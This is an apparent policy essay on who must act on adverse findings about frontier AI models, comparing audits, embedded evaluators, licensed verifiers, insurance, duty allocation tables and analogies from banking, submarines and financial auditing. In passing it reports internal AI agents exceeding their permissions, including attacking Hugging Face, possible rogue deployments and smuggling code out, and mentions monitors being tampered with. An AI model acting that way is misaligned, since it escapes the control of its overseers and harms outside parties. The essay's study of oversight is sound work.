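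Stein and colleagues leave enforcement out of their analysis for brevity, but they recommend that developers commit, before an audit, to specific actions if a model reaches specific results. This would settle who must act and what they must do. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti found that developers' reports did not specify what evidence would count against their conclusions, and such commitments would also fill that gap.

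### Audits with a declared level of assurance

Someone who knows how thorough an audit was can judge how much to rely on it. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels for private auditors, each with a duration, a degree of access and a rough cost estimate.

| Level | Time and access | Estimated cost | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Typically a few weeks, with API access and some non-public information | $300,000 to $600,000 | Gaps between documents and actual practice, and any deliberate concealment |
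| 2. Moderate | Months, with partial access to model internals, internal documents and staff | $1 million or more | Problems in areas they did not sample, and hidden training runs |
| 3. High | Several years, with full access and continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| 4. Very high | Continuous, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

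At the highest level, several teams would verify the company's claims independently of one another, which would reduce the risk that they all rely on the same faulty evidence.

Brundage and colleagues also try to prevent gaps between auditors. One lead auditor would coordinate any subcontractors and take responsibility for the whole audit, including its scope. If a separate firm examined the company's ordinary information security, the lead auditor would still need to see its findings, to avoid missing risks that fall between ordinary threats, such as theft of company secrets, and attacks specific to AI, such as tampering with training data. In Leplat's terms, this is a boundary area, for which the lead auditor would be responsible.

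Charities and frontier developers currently pay for most outside assessments. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to depend less on money from the companies they audit, and called for progress by the end of 2026. They list alternatives such as insurers, a regulator-run fund and an industry levy, but recommend more research instead of choosing one. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board Congress created after the Enron scandal to oversee the auditors of American public companies. It could inspect auditors' work, fine them and withdraw their credentials. It might also ask a second auditor with equal access to repeat an audit, much as technical staff repeated readings in Gujarat.

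Such a body would discipline a careless auditor, but it would not make a developer fix a dangerous model. The company's board, relevant executives and, in some cases, regulators would receive the full report, but Brundage and colleagues do not make any one recipient responsible for carrying out its recommendations. They also warn that auditing could become box-ticking if its standards are too rigid, while loose standards would let developers shop around for a favourable opinion.

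Miles Brundage expects some pressure for audits to come from the market. In Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), he suggests that large customers may demand audits before they buy AI models, and that insurers could demand them too. Developers have a reason to agree because customers can refuse to buy. But a bank that buys a model wants to know that it works and won't harm the bank. It has less reason to ask whether the model could help a stranger build a weapon.

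### Evaluators inside the company and an escalation ladder

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* gives a fuller account of what should happen after an adverse finding. Evaluators would work inside a developer continuously, with the same access as its own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers. They could test monitoring systems, read incident logs and interview staff. The developer would grant requests for further information unless it had a specific reason to refuse, which it would have to share with the evaluators. At a minimum, the evaluators would examine whether the company's models pursue the aims it intended and how it monitors and restricts its AI agents. OpenAI's monitoring and restrictions both failed in July 2026.

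The evaluators could not order any changes. Their findings would instead move up an escalation ladder:

1. A named senior employee responsible for safety, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, reviews the findings and is formally accountable for overseeing the company's response.
2. Serious or unresolved concerns go to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.
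3. If that fails, particularly serious concerns go to a government body, which the developer and the evaluators have agreed on in advance. The proposal treats this step as a later extension.

The evaluators would also publish a detailed report at least once a quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. The developer would then publish a response saying which recommendations it intended to adopt, when it would do so, and why it rejected any others, followed by regular updates. Such responses would have helped Casper, Singh and colleagues tell whether developers had neglected adverse findings or fixed the problems without saying so.

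A formal escalation procedure matters most when a company does not want to act. During METR's pilot inside Anthropic, the company fixed one monitoring bug within a day, but METR's public report describes no procedure for cases where Anthropic refuses to fix a problem METR has found.

The ladder has weaknesses at each step. The named employee works for the company, and may play down a finding or lack the authority to make expensive changes. The board becomes involved only if someone decides that a concern is serious or unresolved, and the proposal sets no criteria for deciding this. Without them, the employee could assume that directors would ask about anything important, while directors assumed that the employee was handling it. A deadline at each step would help, because an unanswered finding would then move up automatically. While participation is voluntary, the step to government might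 deter developers from hosting evaluators at all.

Some of the precedents the proposal cites give inspectors much more power than embedded evaluators, whose silence does not stop a developer from carrying on. Federal law bars American meat plants from slaughtering animals for food unless a federal inspector is present, so production stops if the inspector stays away.

Evaluators who stay for years may also grow too close to the developer. Rotating them and requiring a waiting period before they could take a job there would help, but few people have the necessary skills. Employees may move sensitive conversations to channels that evaluators can't see. The proposal recommends that evaluators avoid significant commercial ties with the developer and any payment that depends on their findings, but it does not settle who should fund them.

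In a September 2026 essay, Leicht proposes that the US government support embedded evaluators from the start by securing access for outside organisations to watch developers continuously and investigate incidents. The evaluators would report their findings, and the government would decide each time whether to intervene. Leicht prefers outsiders because federal agencies lack the expertise and are fighting over who controls AI policy, and because government staff inside private companies would be too intrusive.

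Leicht accepts that evaluators could become captured but thinks a government mandate would make them less dependent on the developers' goodwill. Someone in government would still have to oversee them. The plan would connect evaluators to people with authority. In its simplest form, a White House official would phone a chief executive. But the plan would not oblige officials to use their authority.

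### Responsibility within the developer

An escalation ladder starts with someone inside the company, so it depends on how the company divides its duties. Banks and other large firms often use a model called the three lines of defence. The first line is the managers who run an activity and are responsible for its risks. The second line is the risk and compliance specialists who advise those managers and challenge their decisions. The third line is the internal auditors, who check the work of the first two and report to the board.

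Jonas Schuett applied the model to AI companies in *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023). Research and product teams would be the first line, risk specialists the second, and internal auditors the third. Schuett argues that this could expose gaps in a company's risk coverage and help its board oversee management. At OpenAI in June 2026, a clear first line would have made the team running the cyberattack tests responsible for the danger of an escape, however security staff interpreted the alert. The people in all three lines work for the company, which pays them and can give them any access they need.

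Britain's experience with banks is a warning about this model. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards investigated the industry after the financial crisis and a scandal over rigged interest rates. Its 2013 report, *Changing Banking for Good*, concluded that the three lines had blurred responsibility, diluted accountability and given banks a false sense of security. Staff in risk, compliance and internal audit had lacked the status to challenge the people who ran the business.

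The commission wanted banks to assign important responsibilities to named individuals, and Parliament legislated for this later that year. Since 2016, British regulators have been able to penalise a senior manager if a bank breaks the rules in that manager's area and the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. A rule like this makes it much harder for managers to say they thought someone else was checking.

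Like the Grenfell Tower Inquiry, the commission investigated a failure, so its evidence cannot show how many bad decisions the three lines prevented elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues add that internal audit is not independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance. After an outside audit, internal auditors could still usefully check whether managers had carried out the recommendations.

### Verifiers licensed by the state

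For now, developers choose whether to adopt embedded assessments and the three lines of defence. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield would make outside oversight compulsory through what she calls regulatory markets. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes a system in which governments would license private regulators and hold them accountable for safety standards, and developers would have to pay for the regulators' oversight. Supporters argue that private specialists understand AI better than legislators do and can keep technical standards up to date.

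The non-profit Fathom promotes a related scheme in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. The government would set the safety outcomes it wants, and licensed groups of experts, called independent verification organisations, would compete to check whether companies achieve them. In some versions the scheme is voluntary, and developers that join gain protection from certain lawsuits.

Supporters disagree about what a verifier should examine. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner article by a Fathom writer, compares verification to a crash test of the product rather than an audit of whether a company kept its word. But under the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill before the US House of Representatives, verifiers would audit how the largest developers manage risk and report to federal overseers, according to AI Frontiers. A model could pass a product test while its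 developer monitored internal agents badly, so "passed verification" would mean little unless readers knew which kind of verification it was.

California enacted a much weaker version in September 2026. The law, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until the start of 2028 to set out how organisations can qualify as verifiers and how they can lose that status. It does not give verifiers a right of access or require developers to hire them. A developer may pay its verifier at market rates if the payment does not depend on the result.

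Each verifier must send the agency and the legislature an annual report on its methods and funding, but the report need not include findings about particular models. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. Nobody has to act on an adverse finding. CIO Dive reports that a companion law creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and transparency. Connecticut is also planning a pilot with up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help companies in court without protecting them completely.

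AI Frontiers objects that under the leading bills and laws, developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers. A verifier that competes for customers can attract them by being easy to satisfy. The state could withdraw a lenient verifier's licence, but officials would first have to discover the leniency, which would probably take independent measurements like those in Gujarat.

An article in Fortune (2026) defends the FRONTIER Act by comparing it to aviation regulation, under which a manufacturer that finds a structural problem does not decide alone whether the aircraft is ready to fly. The article uses Boeing as its example, which weakens the comparison because the Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing itself.

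Fathom's own *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* acknowledges that AI evaluation is still an immature profession, without rules on independence, professional standards or accreditation. In it, Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an evaluation company, says she has to help every client define a good result. The law is also largely unsettled on whether the evaluator, the developer or the company using a system is liable if the system passes an evaluation and later causes harm. As long as each can shift responsibility to the others, certification adds a reviewer but does not make anyone accountable for the outcome.

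### Insurers with their own money at stake

An essay in AI Frontiers proposes making liability insurance compulsory for developers instead. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) has republished the essay and made a similar case elsewhere. An insurer that underestimates a danger may lose its own capital, so it has a financial reason to judge the developer accurately. Developers would still pay through their premiums, but an insurer could choose the auditor and require particular safeguards before covering a developer.

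LawAI illustrates the advantage with fire insurance. Making one house fire-resistant also protects its neighbours. The owner has little reason to count that benefit, but an insurer that covers the whole neighbourhood does. Similarly, an insurer that covered several AI developers would gain from safety research that any one of them might neglect. In its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), LawAI adds that liability grows with the risk and lets developers choose their safeguards, which they are often best placed to do cheaply.

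If the law also banned developers from releasing models without insurance, an insurer could block a release by refusing to sell the developer a policy. No other outside checker in these proposals would have that power.

Insurers' ability to judge the danger is much less certain. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that insurers can't see which models their customers use, how the customers govern those models, or whether the safeguards they describe exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify such things. An AI insurer would therefore need auditors with good access, so the problems of access and competence that the other proposals try to solve would remain. Brundage and colleagues think insurers would be natural employers for auditors, but say there is little evidence on how well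 alternative ways of paying auditors work.

The insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked for government permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. If no insurer offered cover, compulsory insurance would either stop developers from operating or force the state to insure them. A policy also pays out only up to a fixed amount, so an insurer has little financial reason to prevent catastrophic losses above that amount.

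### Who has to act on an adverse finding

Embedded assessments come closest to naming one responsible person, though that person oversees a response and does not have to accept every recommendation. The three lines of defence model gives the duty to the managers who run the activity. Most of the other proposals improve the evidence or increase the pressure on developers without specifying who must respond.

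| Proposal | Who pays | Who responds to an adverse finding | Must one party act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing up test design (Thurnherr and colleagues) | Governments, foundations or developers | Outside the proposal | No. It settles only who designs the tests |
| Public and private auditors (Stein and colleagues) | Public budgets and industry fees | The developer, if it has committed to specific actions in advance | Only if the developer makes that commitment |
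| Audits at four levels (Brundage and colleagues) | Left open, but preferably not the audited developer | The board and executives, who receive the full report | No. It adds a reviewer, and a body to supervise reviewers |
| Embedded assessments (*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*) | Left open | A named senior employee, then the board | Yes, but the developer can reject recommendations if it explains why |
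| Government-backed evaluators (Leicht) | Left open | The government, case by case | No. Officials may act but do not have to |
| Three lines of defence (Schuett) | The developer | The managers who run the activity | Yes on paper, though British banks blurred the duty |
| California's licensed verifiers (GovBuddy) | The developer may pay | Nobody in particular | No. It adds an optional reviewer |
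| Compulsory insurance (AI Frontiers) | The developer, through premiums | The insurer, which can raise its price or refuse cover | No, but the insurer pays for covered harm if it misjudges the risk |

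## Separate duties or deliberate overlap

If checkers do less because they count on one another, one remedy is to give them separate duties. A checker who knows that nobody else is examining something has no one to defer to, and if it goes unexamined, everyone can see who was responsible.

Separating duties also has drawbacks. A danger that nobody foresaw may fall outside every party's duties, and a mistake by the party responsible for a duty goes uncorrected because nobody else checks its work. The steelworks Leplat studied had accidents in both overlap areas and boundary areas, and dividing up an overlap area creates new boundaries.

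### Five duties for one hazard

A developer's internal AI agents can act beyond their permissions, for example by breaking into a system they are not supposed to use. METR concluded that agents inside four developers could plausibly have started small rogue deployments in early 2026, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that July.

STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis), the hazard-analysis method built on STAMP, offers a systematic way to find the duties involved. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them, then draw the control structure. For each control action, such as stopping an agent, they ask what would happen if a controller failed to take it, took it when doing so was unsafe, took it at the wrong time or ended it at the wrong moment. Finally, they work out how each error could happen.

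Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to a generic frontier developer whose agents write code. They reconstructed this developer from safety frameworks, system cards, risk reports and laws. These documents described monitoring and access controls in some detail, but named nobody to carry out four tasks:

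- maintaining the policy on what agents may access
- assessing catastrophic risks from internal use
- pausing or restricting a model
- reporting incidents to the regulator

The documents named an executive who could allow temporary internal use of a model before a full audit, but nobody who could cut back its use. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have people responsible for these tasks whom they haven't disclosed.

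Naming more than one team can also make it unclear who decides. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents produced about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in five months, many of them from deliberate tests. The Safety Oversight team and the Security Incident Response and Investigation team reviewed them. Shared review works well if both teams know which of them can stop an agent.

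Other applications of STPA to frontier AI also focus on the developer. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), by Simon Mylius, examines how an agent might smuggle sensitive code out of a company. A developer could use the results to look for gaps in its safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* includes regulation in its control structure but does not cover frontier AI. None of these studies divides duties among a developer, its evaluators and a regulator.

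The allocation below does so for agents that exceed their permissions. The allocation and its deadlines are illustrative, though the 30-minute deadline matches the time OpenAI now gives its responders to confirm that a severe alert is false.

| Duty | Owner | Evidence it needs | Deadline | Who acts if the owner is silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set limits | A named senior executive at the developer | A list of agents' permissions and exceptions, and tests of what the current model can do | Before a new model enters internal use, then every three months | The developer's security staff withdraw all but a minimal set of permissions |
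| Watch | The internal safety team | Complete logs of the agents' actions and reasoning | Pass on a serious alert within 10 minutes | The duty officer pauses any agents that nobody is monitoring |
| Decide to stop | A duty officer who has no stake in the agents' project | The alert, and a list of the systems the agents can reach | Within 30 minutes of the alert | The internal safety team pauses the agents until the officer decides |
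| Test the watching | A third-party evaluator | Permission to stage violations in the live system, and records of how staff handled earlier alerts | Every three months, and after each change of model | The board appoints another evaluator and blocks new permissions until the test is done |
| Verify the repair | The regulator | The incident report, access to the repaired system, and the right to repeat the attack | Within 30 days of the developer reporting a repair | The regulator's parent department sends in a government AI institute, and the agents stay off |

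The last column makes the biggest difference. At present, a model's release goes ahead if an outside evaluator doesn't respond. Under this allocation, the agents are restricted if the evaluator doesn't respond, which gives the developer a reason to follow up with a late evaluator.

It also lets a slow owner hold up work. Leveson describes this risk in an analysis of NASA's Independent Technical Authority, which the agency set up to make safety decisions more independent of programme managers after the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*. If approvals took too long, engineers might start working around the authority. The European Commission's 36 evaluators could easily become a bottleneck if they had to verify every repair.

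A single owner can also be wrong, and strict separation leaves nobody to question the decision. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that a suspicious cyberattack test did not have to stop. Under this allocation, one officer would have had to make that decision and answer for it, but could have made the same mistake.

### What a list of owners can miss

Leveson's group at MIT looked for such weaknesses at NASA with a gap analysis, which matches each safety requirement to the people responsible for it. The group found that staff had no defined way to raise concerns about the officials who handled technical complaints. The plans also didn't assign anyone to make sure engineers and managers learned to use hazard analyses.

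The group then looked for requirements that several parties were responsible for. Leveson warns that each controller may assume the other is doing the work, "and as a result nobody does", which amounts to mutual deference. The group listed about 250 risks. NASA's experts, working separately with a conventional method, listed about 100, all of which were also on the group's list. That favours the structured method, but part of the difference is because the group also considered bodies such as Congress and the White House. NASA may also have thought of some of the other risks and discarded them.

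A company can be assigned a duty and still not carry it out, as when Harley failed to check its cladding materials even though its contract required it to. The painkiller Vioxx is an example from medicine. Merck sold it from 1999 until 2004, then withdrew it because of evidence that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. A scientist at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) linked it to more than 27,000 heart attacks or deaths.

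In a later gap analysis that Leveson describes, every drug safety requirement was assigned to at least one party. The FDA, drug companies and physicians were all responsible for watching for side effects. Leveson thinks this overlap helps if the parties share what they know. But Merck earned $2.5 billion from Vioxx in 2003, which gave it a strong reason to play down bad news, and it never did an animal study of heart risks that the FDA had recommended in 2000. Each responsible party therefore needs independent information and a reason to act on it, as well as a written duty.

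Separate duties may also depend on one another in ways that a table does not show. In Carlucci and colleagues' model, one set of policies determines the agents' permissions, the thresholds for alerts and the rules for reviewing code. Under pressure to work faster, staff may grant exceptions, remove alerts that have never caught anything, and leave the review rules unchanged while agents produce far more code. Each decision may be reasonable, but together they weaken every control. A new AI model can suddenly have a similar effect if the monitors are still tuned to the previous one.

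Carlucci and colleagues derived these patterns from public documents and have not confirmed them inside a company. They suggest detecting the patterns by tracking how long staff take to act on alerts, how much code each reviewer has to check, and how many permission exceptions exist and how long they last. The public would see summaries, and a designated auditor would get the full figures in confidence. Each owner in the table could meet every deadline without noticing this kind of drift, so somebody also has to monitor the duties as a whole.

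### Three arrangements compared

A simple calculation shows when separate owners would catch more hazards than overlapping checkers. The three slack checkers from the earlier example each catch 40% of hazards. Under strict separation, suppose each owner catches 80% of the hazards within its own duty, but 10% of all hazards fall between duties, where nobody looks. The third arrangement keeps these owners and adds an independent spot check, which covers a random half of all matters, including those between duties, and catches 70% of the hazards in the matters it checks.

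| Arrangement | Calculation | Hazards missed |
|---|---|---|
| Three slack, overlapping checkers | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 21.6% |
| Strictly separate owners | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 | 28% |
| Separate owners with a spot check | 0.28 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.7) | 18.2% |

The spot check finds 35% of whatever the owners miss (half of 70%), which reduces the total from 28% to about 18%.

Strict separation does worst here because some hazards fall between duties. If none did, the owners would miss 20% of hazards, slightly fewer than the three slack checkers miss. The owners lose that advantage once more than 2% of hazards fall between duties.

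The spot check gives the best result only if the owners work just as hard when they know about it. If their catch rate falls from 80% to about 74%, separate owners with a spot check do no better than the overlapping checkers. If it falls to about 63%, the spot check only makes up for the owners' lost effort, and the total is back to 28%.

Individual feedback reduced or prevented slackening in the Berlin experiments, and random repeat measurements were part of the system that made Gujarat's auditors more truthful. These results suggest that owners should know the spot check will score their own work, but not which parts it will cover. If knowing this raised their catch rate to 90%, the total missed would fall to about 12%.

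The source that spot checkers choose from matters almost as much. If they choose only from the owners' lists of completed work, they never examine the gaps, and the total missed rises to 21.7%, about the same as for the overlapping checkers. They need another source, such as a random sample of the agents' raw logs. Even that would not cover dangers that leave no trace in the logs, and checkers cannot sample hazards that nobody has imagined.

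The case against overlap also depends on how far the checkers slacken. If each of the three caught 44% of hazards instead of 40%, they would miss 17.6% and do slightly better than separate owners with a spot check. At their diligent rate of 70%, they would miss only 2.7%, by far the best result. However, overlap takes more work because three parties examine everything. With separate owners and a spot check, each matter gets an average of 1.4 examinations, so a developer or regulator would have time to make each one more thorough.

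All these figures are based on the assumption that one party's mistakes do not make another's more likely. But a spot checker who reads only the developer's documents will tend to miss what the owners missed.

Leveson would probably distrust these calculations. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) explains that STAMP was developed partly because engineers struggle to estimate the probabilities of accidents, which Leveson considers unknowable. The paper also lists whether STAMP's usefulness carries over to AI as an open question. Nobody has measured these catch rates for frontier AI, so the calculations are a better guide to which assumptions matter than to which arrangement would work better.

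### Separate powers on submarines

The US Navy has long combined separate duties with repeated independent checks. It created its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, after the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963, killing all 129 people aboard.

Leveson describes how the programme divides authority three ways. The managers responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule can choose only from designs that an independent technical authority has approved. A separate safety and quality office enforces the rules and can challenge both the managers and the technical authority. Contractors, local government overseers and Navy headquarters also carry out audits. About 80% of a typical audit team comes from other SUBSAFE facilities, so most auditors' own work is also open to audit.

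The Navy lost 15 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. When Leveson wrote nearly fifty years later, it had lost none with SUBSAFE certification. The record is impressive, but the comparison exaggerates the programme's effect because accidents were already becoming rarer. Only three of the 15 losses came after the Second World War.

Even in this programme, repeated audits did not keep people alert. In 1986 the Navy concluded that its staff had come to assume that once an audit was complete, a follow-up would find nothing. It had previously audited only individual ships, but it then began auditing every level of the programme every two years, including headquarters, so that the people who did the checking were also checked.

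SUBSAFE has advantages that AI oversight lacks. The Navy writes its safety requirements into its contracts with private companies and can refuse to certify a submarine, while no single body has authority over everyone who checks frontier AI. The programme also covers only keeping the hull watertight and recovering from flooding, and it accepts only verifiable evidence. AI regulators could copy that narrow focus more easily than the Navy's power over its contractors. They could start by requiring separate owners and independent checks for only one hazard, such as agents escaping from tests.

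### Rules for relying on someone else's work

Financial auditors let checkers overlap but restrict how far one may rely on another. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) sets international standards for this, including two on using other auditors' work. *ISA 610 (Revised 2013), Using the Work of Internal Auditors* (2013) applies when an outside auditor wants to use work by the client's own internal auditors. *ISA 600 (Revised)* (2022) applies when other auditors examine parts of a corporate group, such as subsidiaries, for the auditor of the whole group.

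An auditor who signs an opinion on a set of accounts cannot excuse a mistake by pointing to someone else's check. Under ISA 610, the outside auditor has "sole responsibility" for the opinion, and using internal auditors' work does not reduce it. In a group audit, the partner in charge remains ultimately responsible. The group auditor's report must not mention the other auditors unless the law requires it, in which case the report must also state that mentioning them does not diminish the partner's or the firm's responsibility.

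Before using internal auditors' work, the outside auditor must decide whether they are objective and competent and work systematically, with quality control. If any of these is missing, the outside auditor may not use their work, however strong the others are. The outside auditor must also make all the significant judgements, and do more of the work directly when it involves more judgement or a higher risk of error. An outside auditor who does use the internal auditors' work must repeat some of it and record how it was tested.

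Applied to frontier AI, these rules would require an evaluator or regulator to do the following before relying on a developer's tests.

| Rule in auditing | What to check | What to state |
|---|---|---|
| The person who signs keeps the responsibility | Whether the evidence is strong enough to defend the conclusion without blaming the developer | The conclusion for which the evaluator or regulator takes responsibility |
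| The people doing the original work must be objective | Whether the internal safety team can go directly to the board, who decides its pay, and what it may tell outsiders | Any restrictions or conflicts of interest |
| They must be competent and systematic | Their skills, time and quality control, and whether their tests drew out the model's full ability | Which model and which questions the tests covered |
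| Higher risk or more judgement means less reliance | Which questions are the most dangerous or the hardest to settle | Which of these the evaluator or regulator examined directly |
| Repeat some of the work | A sample of the developer's tests, including some of the most important | Which tests were repeated, and whether the results matched |
| Refuse an opinion if restrictions leave too little evidence | Whether the missing information could change the conclusion | That there is no conclusion, and why |

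Rules like these would demand a lot. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, relied partly on OpenAI's monitoring and benchmark scores. Under such rules, METR would also have had to repeat some of the benchmarks and either test the monitoring, which it could not do through an API, or leave it out of the reasons for its conclusions.

METR came closer to this standard after the attack on Hugging Face, when it checked OpenAI's transcripts for gaps before using them.

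ISA 610 also warns that auditors who have provided internal audit services to a client may not be sceptical enough of their own work when they later rely on it. A biosecurity specialist who helped design a developer's tests would be in the same position when asked to evaluate them, so someone else should do that evaluation.

Refusing to give an opinion would also avoid Buck Shlegeris's dilemma over how to rate a developer that withholds information. IAASB rules require a group auditor to turn down or leave an engagement if management's restrictions would make an opinion impossible. If the law does not allow that, the auditor must do as much of the audit as possible and then state that they are not giving an opinion.

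These standards set out what auditors must do but do not guarantee that they do it. AI evaluators would therefore need their own inspector, like the "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose.

They would also need a reason to sign. A public company must have an auditor's opinion on its accounts, so an auditor's refusal causes it serious trouble. No AI evaluator has to give an opinion on a frontier model, so if one refused to draw a conclusion today, the developer could usually release the model anyway.
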